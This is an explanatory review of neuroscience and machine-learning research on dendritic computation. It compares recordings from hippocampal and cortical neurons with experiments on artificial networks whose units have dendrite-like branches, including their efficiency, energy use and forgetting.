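In the CA2 cells, Wu and colleagues found 57 events confined to one branch in two hours of recording, all in 4 of the 12 cells. Calcium events confined to one branch were 23 times rarer than calcium events at the soma. They conclude that dendrites in CA2 do not normally act as "autonomous calculators". However, they counted only events that appeared in both voltage and calcium, so they would have missed a brief local spike that let in little calcium.

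Other studies have found isolated events to be more common. In another set of voltage recordings from CA1, the soma fired 0.67 times a second on average, while the tuft dendrites produced 1.4 fast spikes a second. Spikes that travelled back from the soma could account for at most about half of the tuft's total, so the rest must have been local, unless the researchers mistook some noise for spikes. A team that recorded voltage and calcium together in CA1 also reported that isolated dendritic spikes were common. Differences between cell types therefore can't fully explain the disagreement. The counts also depend on which branches researchers record and how large a signal must be to count as a spike.

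### CA3 dendrites that change before or after the soma

The strongest evidence for independent dendrites comes from *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons*, which Asako Noguchi, Satoshi Terada, Attila Losonczy and colleagues published in *Science* in July 2026. They studied pyramidal cells in CA3, the region that sends much of CA1's input. Many of these are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. According to the abstract, the team used fast three-dimensional voltage imaging, corrected for the animal's movements, to record along dendrites and somas while mice navigated in virtual reality.

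The mice earned drops of water at certain places. The team then changed either the place where the water appeared or the whole virtual environment, and compared where each dendrite and soma became active. UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026) summarises the results:

- In familiar surroundings, activity in the dendrites generally matched that of the soma.
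- After the reward moved, the soma adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern of activity.
- In a new environment, some dendrites changed first, and the soma adopted the new pattern only after repeated exploration.

Mesa (2026) reports in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* that after a reward moved, dendrites near the soma changed faster than distant ones. In a new environment, the distant dendrites changed first, and the nearby ones changed later, along with the soma. When the mice rested, dendrites that had been active together during navigation were also active together during sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of synchronised activity that researchers associate with storing memories.

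A dendrite that simply followed the soma could not produce these results. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, Losonczy said that dendrites might serve as local "memory devices", and the neuroscientist Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, who was not involved in the work, compared a single neuron to a neural network.

It is less clear whether the dendrites did any computing. Gabrielle Girardeau, another outside researcher, told Mesa that CA3 cells are so densely connected to one another that a dendrite's apparent independence could come from the surrounding network. If many other CA3 cells keep firing at the old reward site and happen to connect to one distant branch, that branch will be active there too, even if it only adds up its inputs. The memory would then be in the other cells or their connections. Likewise, in a new environment, a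 branch could change before the soma because the cells that connect to it changed early.

One way to test this would be to image both the glutamate arriving at a branch and the branch's voltage. If the inputs changed at the same time as the voltage, the network would be enough to explain the result. If the voltage changed while the inputs stayed the same, something in the branch or its synapses must have changed. Losonczy's team is still looking for the mechanism, which Losonczy thinks must include a flexible way to connect groups of synapses to the soma and disconnect them.

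Calcium recordings from the same region showed less independence. Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, imaged 34 active CA3 cells in 15 mice that were learning or had learned to find water in two virtual corridors. Most calcium events appeared in the soma and several dendrites at once. Within about 100 micrometres of the soma, the size of an event in a dendrite closely followed its size at the soma, but this relationship weakened farther out. A minority of events were much larger in the dendrite than in the soma, which suggests they began in the dendrite.

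The two CA3 studies partly agree, because Noguchi and colleagues also found that dendrites usually matched the soma in familiar surroundings. The differences they report appeared after something changed. Balind and colleagues cite earlier calcium recordings from CA1 in which local dendritic activity sometimes preceded a new place field, the area in which a place cell fires, so dendritic activity may be able to change before the soma's in CA1 as well as in CA3.

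### A rule in the dendrite and a sound in the soma

In the preprint *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in Ning-long Xu's group in Shanghai imaged the apical dendrite and soma of the same layer 5 cells in the auditory cortex. They chose neurons whose axons carry the cortex's output to deeper parts of the brain. The mice had to sort sounds into categories under a rule that changed from time to time, and they had to infer the current rule. The soma's activity mainly reflected the sound, whereas the dendrite's mainly reflected the rule.

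The team then inhibited the dendrites with light while recording from the cells. Without the rule signal in the dendrites, the somas no longer produced the output needed for flexible sorting. This result goes further than the CA3 recordings because it shows that dendritic activity affected what the cell sent to the rest of the brain. As with the earlier experiments on tuft dendrites, though, such inhibition can also reduce a cell's firing in general.

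Xu's group published work in *Science* on 16 October 2026. Xu says in Dong's report for the news agency Xinhua (2026) that the research revises the view of a neuron as a simple node in a network and shows that a single neuron can carry out the computation behind flexible behaviour.

How far the result departs from the perceptron depends on what the rule changes. A weighted sum is enough if a new rule only moves the boundary between two categories. For example, a cell might need to fire for tones above 10 kilohertz under one rule and above 14 kilohertz under the other. A point neuron can do this with one input for pitch and an inhibitory input that is active under the second rule, since the inhibition raises the pitch needed to reach the threshold. If the rule swaps the two categories, the cell has to compute XOR of the rule and the sound's category, which a single weighted sum cannot do.

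Separate signals in the dendrite and soma also don't prove that the cell combines them nonlinearly. Zhang and colleagues interpret their findings as nonlinear integration, and layer 5 cells have a mechanism for it in the calcium spike. A direct test would compare the cell's responses to the sound alone, the rule signal alone, and both together, as Larkum and colleagues did with injected currents.

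### When one nonlinearity is enough

Modellers can give a simulated cell inputs like those it would receive in a living brain, where experimenters can't yet record every input to a cell. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a CA1 cell with 200 inhibitory and 2,000 excitatory inputs. The excitatory inputs behaved like place cells as an imaginary animal ran around a circular track. The team placed 240 of them in 4 to 12 clusters, each on a single branch, and scattered the rest.

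They then looked for the simplest formula that predicted the voltage at the soma from the incoming spikes. They left output spikes out of the simulation because these would have hidden smaller changes in the voltage. A two-layer formula explained 96% of the variance in the voltage, about as much as a deep network did. More complex formulas raised this only to 98%.

The remaining errors were systematic, because the formulas kept missing spikelets, which are small, sharp rises in voltage at the soma that occur when a branch produces a sodium spike. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the simulation again with the dendritic sodium channels blocked and subtracted the result from the original voltage. This separated the part of the soma's voltage that depended on those channels from the rest.

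For the part without sodium spikes, a formula that added all the inputs and applied one global nonlinearity to the total came within about 2 percentage points of a formula with several branches. The single-nonlinearity formula is close to a point neuron in which each input's effect fades over time. The NMDA receptors still worked in this simulation and made clustered inputs add slightly supralinearly, but under this steady stream of input their effect was too mild to require separate branches.

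One curve was not enough to predict the part that depended on sodium channels. Separating the inputs into the right groups improved the predictions by about 30%. Giving each group its own internal dynamics more than doubled the accuracy compared with fixed curves. A fixed curve fails because its output stays high for as long as its input does, while a sodium spike ends after a millisecond or so even if the input continues. Even the best formulas explained less than 70% of the variance in this part.

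Spikelets contributed little to the total variance but affected when the cell fired. When the team allowed the soma to fire again, they could predict its output spikes substantially better from a voltage trace that included the spikelets than from one without them. The AUC, the measure used to judge the copies of layer 5 cells, did not show this difference because milliseconds without spikes dominate it, so a copy can score well while missing part of what the branches do.

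Kim and colleagues' conclusion depends on how often real CA1 branches start local sodium spikes. Branches in their simulated cell started them because the team had grouped related inputs on the same branch. A formula with one nonlinearity might be accurate most of the time in the voltage recordings where nearly all fast dendritic spikes came back from the soma, but it would be less accurate in the recordings with many local spikes.

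### Comparing the recordings

The studies differ in the type of cell, in what the mice were doing and in what the researchers measured:

| Cells | State or task | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2/3, touch cortex | Anaesthetised or resting | Voltage | Mostly shared, with few isolated spikes |
| CA1 | Moving in a virtual environment | Voltage | Two or three compartments |
| CA2 | Walking along a virtual track | Voltage and calcium | Voltage mostly shared, calcium more variable |
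| CA3 | Navigating after rewards or surroundings changed | Voltage | Some dendrites lag behind or lead the soma |
| CA3 | Navigating mostly familiar corridors | Calcium | Mostly synchronous, less so far from the soma |
| Layer 5, auditory cortex | Sorting sounds under changing rules | Two-photon imaging | Rule in the dendrite, sound in the soma |

Dendrites differed most clearly from the soma when the task changed and the mice had to adapt. Those experiments also used other types of cell, so the link to the task could be a coincidence. But in the CA3 voltage recordings, dendrites in the same region matched the soma before the change and differed from it afterwards, which suggests that the task matters. Dendrites may therefore differ little from the soma when a mouse is resting.

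The two groups also measured different kinds of independence. Wong-Campos and colleagues compared voltage between parts of the cell from moment to moment, while Noguchi and colleagues compared where in the environment each part became active. Two branches could share most of their rapid voltage changes and still prefer slightly different places, so a high voltage correlation in one study doesn't contradict separate place preferences in the other.

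### Effects on firing and effects on learning

Several of these studies suggest that dendrites matter more for changing synapses than for determining when the cell fires. In the layer 2/3 cells, the size of a back-propagating spike in the distant dendrites depended on the cell's recent firing. When light made the soma fire steadily, the first spike reached these dendrites at about half the size of later ones. Spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds after firing began were about 13% larger than those that followed. A sudden increase in firing therefore sends a stronger signal into the dendrites than a single spike or a long steady train.

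Wu and colleagues measured calcium in CA2 and found a related effect. Groups of up to three spikes caused no detectable calcium signal in the most distant dendrites, but bursts of four or more caused one 46% of the time, and more often in branches that had been slightly depolarised during the previous 100 milliseconds. They propose that a burst signals strong firing to the whole cell, while each branch's recent input determines whether calcium enters that branch. Learning could then be specific to single branches even if the cell fires as one unit.

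This would help a cell strengthen the inputs that contributed to a burst, but unlike the error signals in backpropagation, it would not indicate whether the burst was a mistake. Neither team measured whether synapses changed. Such a change is hard to assume in CA2, because synapses there resist many of the procedures that strengthen synapses elsewhere in the hippocampus.

In CA3, Balind and colleagues found that long calcium events that spread through the whole cell, probably dendritic plateaus, only occasionally produced a new place field. Faster events that seemed to start in the dendrites often preceded a temporary rise in the soma's activity, but this rise was not tied to any place. The team suggests that the cell had become more excitable or was receiving more input, so the dendritic event need not have caused the rise.

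Experiments that interfere with dendrites can separate the two roles more directly, but their results so far differ. Maristany de las Casas and colleagues found that inhibiting tuft dendrites in the frontal motor cortex slowed relearning but left a learned behaviour intact, which suggests a role in learning. In the auditory cortex, Zhang and colleagues found that inhibiting apical dendrites changed the cells' output during the task itself. The tasks may explain the difference, since a mouse may need the dendrites' contribution to respond correctly when it has to keep track of a changing rule, but not when it already knows which rule applies.

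## Artificial networks built from units with dendrites

Engineers can give artificial units branches and measure whether the network improves, regardless of what dendrites do in a living animal. A large enough network of point neurons can already approximate any continuous function, so branches don't let it represent anything new. But they might help a network learn with fewer adjustable parameters, forget less or use less energy. Results so far depend heavily on what the experimenters kept equal in their comparisons.

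### Branches with 16 pixels each

In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Chavlis and Poirazi built an image classifier with two hidden layers, one of dendrites and one of somas. Each dendrite takes a weighted sum of 16 pixels, applies a leaky ReLU and sends the result to a single soma. The soma takes a weighted sum of its dendrites' outputs and applies another leaky ReLU. Every soma connects to every output unit.

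The team trained these networks by backpropagation and compared them with fully connected networks that had the same number of units in each layer. The dendritic networks have fewer connections, so they have far fewer trainable parameters. For 28 × 28 pixel images in ten classes, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units has about 536,000 parameters, while a dendritic network with 512 dendrites and 256 somas has about 12,000.

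Chavlis and Poirazi tried several ways of choosing the pixels. In one version each dendrite received 16 random pixels, and in another a 4 × 4 patch from a random place in the image. A third version grouped the patches of each soma's dendrites around a common point. In a fourth, every dendrite received the whole image, which removes most of the saving. The table gives the best accuracy that some of these networks reached at any size.

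| Task | Ordinary network | Random pixels | Local patches | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Clothing | 89.3% | 89.6% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Japanese characters | 91.6% | 91.1% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Letters and digits | 83.4% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Small colour photographs | 49.1% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 60.1% |

Except on the photographs, the differences are small, and Chavlis and Poirazi claim only, in the published abstract, that their networks "match or outperform" ordinary ones. The networks differ much more in size. The versions with restricted sampling matched the best ordinary network with 10 to 1,000 times fewer adjustable numbers.

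The dendritic networks also overfitted less. A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images but gets worse on new ones, and its errors on those often become more confident. The test loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, was 2.09 for the ordinary network on letters and digits and 0.61 for the dendritic network with local patches. On the clothing images, the test loss rose as the ordinary network grew, but not as the dendritic networks did. Standard remedies, such as stopping the training early, helped the ordinary network but did not close the gap. Having fewer weights to memorise with can't fully explain the difference, because the dendritic network that received whole images had many weights and still overfitted less.

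The gap was widest when the networks received the clothing images one class at a time instead of mixed together. The network with local patches reached 59.7% accuracy, and the ordinary one reached 28.5%.

These ordinary networks are a weak baseline for classifying photographs. ResNet-18, a convolutional network from 2015, scores about 93% on the same collection. Each of its units receives only a small patch of its layer's input, so image networks have long used restricted sampling. Convolutional networks also apply the same weights at every position, unlike the dendritic network.

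To separate the effect of the sampling from that of the branches, Chavlis and Poirazi gave the same restricted inputs to ordinary networks and to networks with randomly missing connections. Both controls reduced the dendritic networks' advantage but did not remove it. The remaining advantage was in an efficiency score that combines accuracy with the logarithm of the network's size and training time, so it is hard to tell how much it would matter in practice.

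The team counted parameters and did not measure energy use, though a press release from its institute in Crete, FORTH's *Artificial Neural Networks with Dendrites* (2025), presents the design as a solution to AI's high energy use. The team's software also stores the connections that the design omits and resets them to zero after every training step, which adds computation.

### Four branched units against eight simple ones

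Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, giving both networks the same number of weights. The lead author, Xundong Wu, is not the Wu of the CA2 recordings. Poirazi is also a co-author. She and Xundong Wu had contributed to an earlier review, *Dendritic Computing* (Acharya, Basu and colleagues), which proposed dendrites as a path to more powerful and more efficient machine learning. The new results support the claim that dendrites make learning more efficient better than the claim that they make it more powerful.

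In Wu and colleagues' network, every branch of a unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function, and the soma simply adds the results. A unit with four branches therefore has four times as many weights as a point neuron with the same inputs, so the team reduced the number of units to compensate:

| | Point neurons | Units with four branches |
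|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the layer | 8 | 4 |
| Units | 8 | 4 |
| Weighted sums | 8 | 16 |
| Weights | 8 × 8 = 64 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| Outputs sent to the next layer | 8 | 4 |

A layer of units with K branches each has the same number of weights as a layer of point neurons if it has 1/√K as many units. With 16 branches per unit, the layer has a quarter as many units, and a quarter as many signals pass between layers.

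The team applied this to ResNet-18 and trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 4, 16 or 64 branches per unit and repeated the comparison with networks 4 and 16 times as large. With equal numbers of weights, branched and ordinary networks reached about the same accuracy on both training and new images, as long as the branched network had at least a quarter as many units per layer as the standard ResNet-18. At the standard size, 64 branches left only an eighth as many units, too few to match the ordinary network's accuracy.

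The equal accuracy is a little surprising, because adding up the branches' outputs discards information. The next layer receives the same 5 whether one branch contributed 5 or two contributed 2 and 3. Wu and colleagues don't fully understand why this does so little harm. They suggest that the branches may act as a compressed approximation of a larger table of weights.

Earlier studies had used sparse networks, in which most connections are missing, so Wu and colleagues also removed 85% of the weights from both kinds of network. Accuracy fell, but the branched networks again did about as well as ordinary ones of equal size. They conclude that the earlier gains came mainly from sparse connections and small branches, which left fewer weights redundant. In their view, Chavlis and Poirazi showed the benefits of a particular sparse layout without separating them from the benefit of sparsity itself.

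This is consistent with the tenfold gain in storage that Poirazi and Mel calculated for a single neuron. A single linear cell gains little from extra synapses from the same input, but in a network an engineer can assign those weights to other point neurons.

### Why moving a number costs more than adding it

Wu and colleagues think the main advantage of branches is that they reduce the number of signals. They cite figures from a 2022 article by William Dally, according to which a chip may use about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 65,000 times as much. The difference comes mostly from distance, because a chip has to charge a wire to send a bit, and a longer wire takes more charge. The circuit that adds two numbers is tiny, while the main memory is usually on a separate chip.

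Branches don't reduce the number of weights that the chip has to fetch, however, so the saving depends on how often it can reuse each weight. Take a layer of point neurons with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and a layer of four-branch units with 500 of each. Both have a million weights. Suppose the chip fetches each weight once for a whole batch of examples, and adds up the branches before it writes anything back to memory. The total traffic is then:

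| Examples in the batch | Point neurons | Four-branch units | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,002,000 numbers | 1,001,000 numbers | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 2 million | 33% |
| 10,000 | 21 million | 11 million | 48% |

A company that runs a model for many users at once could save a lot this way, but someone running one on a laptop for a single conversation would save almost nothing. Convolutional networks could benefit even when processing a single image, because they reuse each weight at many positions.

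A branched layer can need less memory during training than a layer of point neurons if its branches use ReLUs. Backpropagation stores intermediate results for its backward pass, and a branched layer produces more of them. In the small example above, the branched layer has 16 branch results and 4 outputs, against 8 outputs for the point neurons. At 16 bits per number, storing them all would take 320 bits against 128. But with ReLUs, the backward pass needs only the slope of each branch, which is 0 or 1 and fits into a single bit, so the branched layer needs 4 × 16 + 16 = 80 bits.

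Longer connections also use more energy in the brain. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate by Levy and Calvert that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. They also calculated the total length of axon that a layer of branched cells would need. With 16 branches per cell, the layer has a quarter as many incoming axons as an unbranched layer with the same number of synapses, but each axon has to reach four times as many synapses. On a flat sheet, the length of the shortest wire that joins randomly scattered points grows as the square root of their number. Each axon is therefore twice as long, and the total length is halved. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to carry signals along the dendrites, because the team had too little data on it.

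Branches could help in a different way on chips that calculate weighted sums inside memory. These chips store weights in grids that are often too small for a whole layer, so each grid calculates part of a sum, and the chip has to store, move and add the parts. *CADC* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats each grid as a dendrite and applies a ReLU to its partial sum, which turns negative values into zeros that the chip can skip. In the paper's example, nine partial sums of 8 bits take up 72 bits. If six of them are zero, a 9-bit list of the positions and the three remaining sums take up 33 bits.

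In a simulation of ResNet-18 on the small colour photographs, this cut the overhead of storing and moving partial sums by 29.3% and of adding them by 47.9%. On the smallest grids, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.1%. Using a square-root function instead, which imitates sublinear summation, lowered accuracy to 60.8%. Dong and colleagues simulated the circuit in detail but did not report measurements from a finished chip.

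### A dendrite that recognises the task

A network that learns one task and then another usually gets much worse at the first, because learning the second changes the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, tried to reduce it with dendrites that switch units on or off according to the task. Most of the team worked at Numenta, which develops AI based on neuroscience.

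Each unit takes an ordinary weighted sum of its input x and multiplies it by a gate:

output = (w·x + b) × σ(d)

Here σ is the sigmoid, and d is the strongest response of any of the unit's dendritic segments to a second input, the context, which indicates the task. Suppose the weighted sum is 3. If the strongest response is +4, the gate σ(d) is 0.98 and the output is 2.95. If it is −4, the gate is 0.02 and the output is 0.05.

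Only the most active units in each layer keep their outputs, and the rest are set to zero. Backpropagation then updates only the weights of the active units and of one dendritic segment in each. If two tasks activate different units, learning the second does little harm to performance on the first.

In one test, networks learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. The context for each task was the average of its training images. During testing, the network was not told the task, so the program chose the average closest to the new image. After learning 10 tasks in a row, the network correctly classified 94.6% of images from all the tasks, and after 100 tasks it classified 81.4% correctly. When the program also had to detect task changes during training, the score after 100 tasks was 76.9%. Networks with only the dendrites or only the sparse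 activity did much worse. Adding an existing method that protects important weights raised the score after 100 tasks from 81.4% to 91.6%.

With 100 tasks, the gates needed about 320 million extra weights, because each of the 4,096 hidden units had 100 segments and each segment had a weight for each of the 784 numbers in the context. That is more than 50 times as many weights as the network used for the images. Anyone who can identify the task this reliably could instead train 100 small separate networks, which would forget nothing. The dendritic network's potential advantage over separate networks is that it could share learning between related tasks, but tasks with randomly scrambled pixels have little in common.

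The robot test is more convincing on this point. A simulated arm had to learn ten tasks together, such as opening a drawer and pushing an object, and several of them required similar movements. The dendritic network succeeded 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary network given the same information about which task it was doing. An ordinary network with 1.7 million more weights did no better, at 73.1%. Results varied a lot between training runs. When the team kept the best of five runs for each starting point, the dendritic network succeeded 95.6% of the time and the ordinary one 88.2%.

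Later work built on the idea but did not establish it as a general solution. Chavlis and Poirazi cite a 2023 model by Willem Wybo and colleagues in which dendritic modulation also helped with several tasks at once. But they criticise Iyer and colleagues' design for having too many parameters, and Wu and colleagues point out that Iyer's networks were shallow. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues still listed catastrophic forgetting as a major limitation of artificial networks.

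### When shunting inhibition and branch shape helped

All these networks treat inhibition as subtraction, whereas real inhibitory synapses often work by opening a leak. This is called shunting inhibition. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, trained networks of both kinds. For a branch at the tip of the tree, with total excitation E and total inhibition I, the two rules are:

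additive: u = E − I

shunting: u = E / (1 + E + I)

The 1 stands for the membrane's resting leak. An S-shaped function with a learned slope and midpoint then converts u into the branch's output. Each branch closer to the soma also receives the outputs of the branches beyond it.

In theory, shunting makes a branch less sensitive to the overall brightness of an image. If E is 2 and I is 1, the additive rule gives 1 and the shunting rule gives 0.50. Doubling the brightness doubles the additive result to 2 but raises the shunting result only to 0.57. This advantage weakens in dim light, because the fixed leak then dominates. At a tenth of the original brightness, the additive result falls to 0.1 and the shunting result to 0.15.

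Contrary to this prediction, strong changes in brightness hurt the trained shunting networks more than the additive ones. Safaai and colleagues trained 64 neurons, each with 120 branch compartments arranged in four levels, on the small colour photographs and then altered the test images. The shunting networks coped better with strong random noise in individual pixels, keeping 12.4 percentage points more of their above-chance accuracy than the additive networks. When all 120 compartments connected directly to the soma instead, the additive networks coped better with noise.

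The shape of the tree mattered less than the choice of inputs. On unaltered images, arranging the same 120 compartments in more levels did not help, and noticeably lowered accuracy under the additive rule. Giving each branch a local region of the image helped under both rules, in agreement with Chavlis and Poirazi. When the network had few neurons, spreading a limited number of synapses over branches also worked better than putting them all on the soma, but the advantage shrank as the number of neurons grew. This fits Wu and colleagues' conclusion that extra point neurons can replace branches.

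Small branches reduced accuracy when noise was strong, because a branch with few inputs averages out less of the random error before the nonlinearity can amplify it. Grouping each shunting neuron's 6,000 synapses into 2 compartments instead of 120 raised accuracy under strong noise by 13.9 points.

Training may also leave parts of a tree almost unused, so having many branches doesn't show that a network relies on them. Safaai and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the outermost branches with their averages, so that these branches no longer carried any information about the image. The shunting and additive networks had started out about equally accurate, but accuracy fell by 26.1 points in the shunting networks and by only 1.2 in the additive ones.

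Shunting did better in two more demanding settings. In networks with five layers of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, shunting was 3.2 points more accurate than addition, although both did worse than with fewer layers. In a task where a cue changed the correct answer for each handwritten character while brightness and noise varied, shunting outperformed addition by 3.3 points and also outperformed an ordinary network with as many weights.

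The largest test used AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Safaai and colleagues replaced two of its large final layers with 4,096 dendritic neurons and a smaller group of inhibitory neurons. When the replacement had about 1.4 million weights, the shunting version was 1.3 points more accurate than a sparse ordinary network that had also learned which connections to keep. But it was still less accurate than the original AlexNet, and pruning the original layers to a similar number of weights and retraining them worked about as well.

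These networks are also small only after training. The program stores a weight for every possible connection while it learns which ones to keep. The 64-neuron network had about 47 million parameters to train, and the finished version used 384,000 synapses. An equivalent network without dendrites had about 396,000 parameters to train. Anyone claiming that dendrites save parameters should therefore specify whether the saving is during training or afterwards.

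### What current networks already multiply

Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, are typical of language models whose developers publish the weights and usually the design. They consist of many layers of weighted sums with the same fixed nonlinear function throughout, and they have no branches with their own voltages or channels. Unlike a plain perceptron layer, they also multiply signals by one another.

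One place where this happens is the gated unit. In these models, a hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of the same input, p and q, and outputs:

p × σ(p) × q

This unit resembles Iyer and colleagues' unit, in which a gate also multiplies a weighted sum, but here the gate depends on the ordinary input instead of a separate context. A single gated unit followed by a threshold can compute XOR. If p and q both equal x₁ − x₂, the output is 0 when both inputs are on or both are off, 0.73 when only the first is on, and 0.27 when only the second is on. A threshold of 0.2 gives the right answer in all four cases. So the argument that artificial neurons are primitive because they can't compute XOR doesn't apply to the units in many current language models.

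Attention multiplies signals too. For each word or word fragment, the network calculates a list of numbers called a query, and a key and a value for each earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key to get scores, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the values. Suppose two earlier words have values of 10 and 0. If their scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the average is 8.8. If a different query changes the scores to −2 and 0, the average is 1.2. The first word's effect changes without any change to the network's stored weights, whereas a trained perceptron gives an input the same weight whatever the other inputs are.

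Engineers arrived at these operations without reference to dendrites. Noam Shazeer compared several gated units in 2020 and found that they improved language models, but did not explain why. Gated units also resemble dendrites only loosely, since they have no equivalent of distance along a branch or of a voltage that fades over time. A network can still benefit when its inputs modify one another's effects, as they do on a dendrite, and designers can implement this with operations that existing chips perform well.

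Some large models also use only some of their parameters for each word, much as Iyer's network activates different units for different tasks. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. It divides many of its layers into "experts" and uses a small calculation to select among them. Wu and colleagues note that the experts may be on different machines, so combining their results requires a lot of communication, and they ask whether local branches could do the same job with less.

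Artificial neural networks can now do advanced mathematics. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Almost all modern AI relies on point neurons, according to Hu and colleagues' review of October 2026. The leading companies don't publish the full designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check every component. But if these systems also rely on point neurons, advanced mathematics does not require units with dendrites.

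### What the simple unit may still cost

These successes don't show that the point neuron is the most efficient or flexible choice. A brain runs on about 20 watts, as Hu and colleagues point out, while the computers behind large models draw megawatts. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, more than 100,000 times as many. People also keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

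Point neurons have also had an unfair advantage. Chip designers have spent years making weighted sums fast, and programmers have refined training methods for networks that use them. A better unit could lose out simply because it runs slowly on this hardware. Nobody has trained a dendritic network at anything like the scale of a leading language model. The standard ResNet-18 has about 12 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

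The differences between brains and computers have many possible causes besides dendrites. A computer that draws megawatts may be serving thousands of people at once, which complicates comparing its power use with that of one brain. Brains also use slow signals, store memories where they compute, and start life with structure shaped by evolution. Showing that the point neuron causes any of these differences would require an experiment that changes only the unit.

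Wu and colleagues come closest to such an experiment on energy. They found that the number of signals fell with no loss of accuracy, but much of their case for energy savings rests on estimates of memory traffic and wiring. Hu and colleagues accept that the savings from sparse activity in the brain won't transfer automatically to ordinary graphics processors, which work best on dense blocks of numbers. Such savings will probably require chips that compute only when a signal arrives.

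The evidence that networks with dendrites need less training data is weaker. Hu and colleagues list vision systems, modelled partly on the wiring of the eye, that match larger networks at classifying motion with 90% less training data. But that advantage may come from the systems' built-in knowledge about motion rather than from dendrites. Hu and colleagues also compare dendritic networks to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace each weight with a small adjustable curve and have reached higher accuracy with fewer parameters on some problems. However, when Runpeng Yu and colleagues tested Kolmogorov–Arnold networks against ordinary networks of equal size in 2024, the ordinary networks did better on most tasks other than fitting mathematical formulas.

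Dendrites might make a network more flexible by letting it learn locally and continuously, without a separate backward pass. According to Hu and colleagues, the methods that could replace backpropagation have not yet matched it on ImageNet or on large language models. Iyer's network, which forgot less, still used backpropagation.

An experiment on a language model could test the energy claim more directly. Wu and colleagues have already put branched units into the feedforward layers of a transformer, with results similar to those for images. A follow-up could train a much larger model with branched units and another with today's gated units and the same number of weights, then measure the energy each uses per word on the same chip. The gated model would be the right comparison because it already has some of the multiplication that a plain point neuron lacks.
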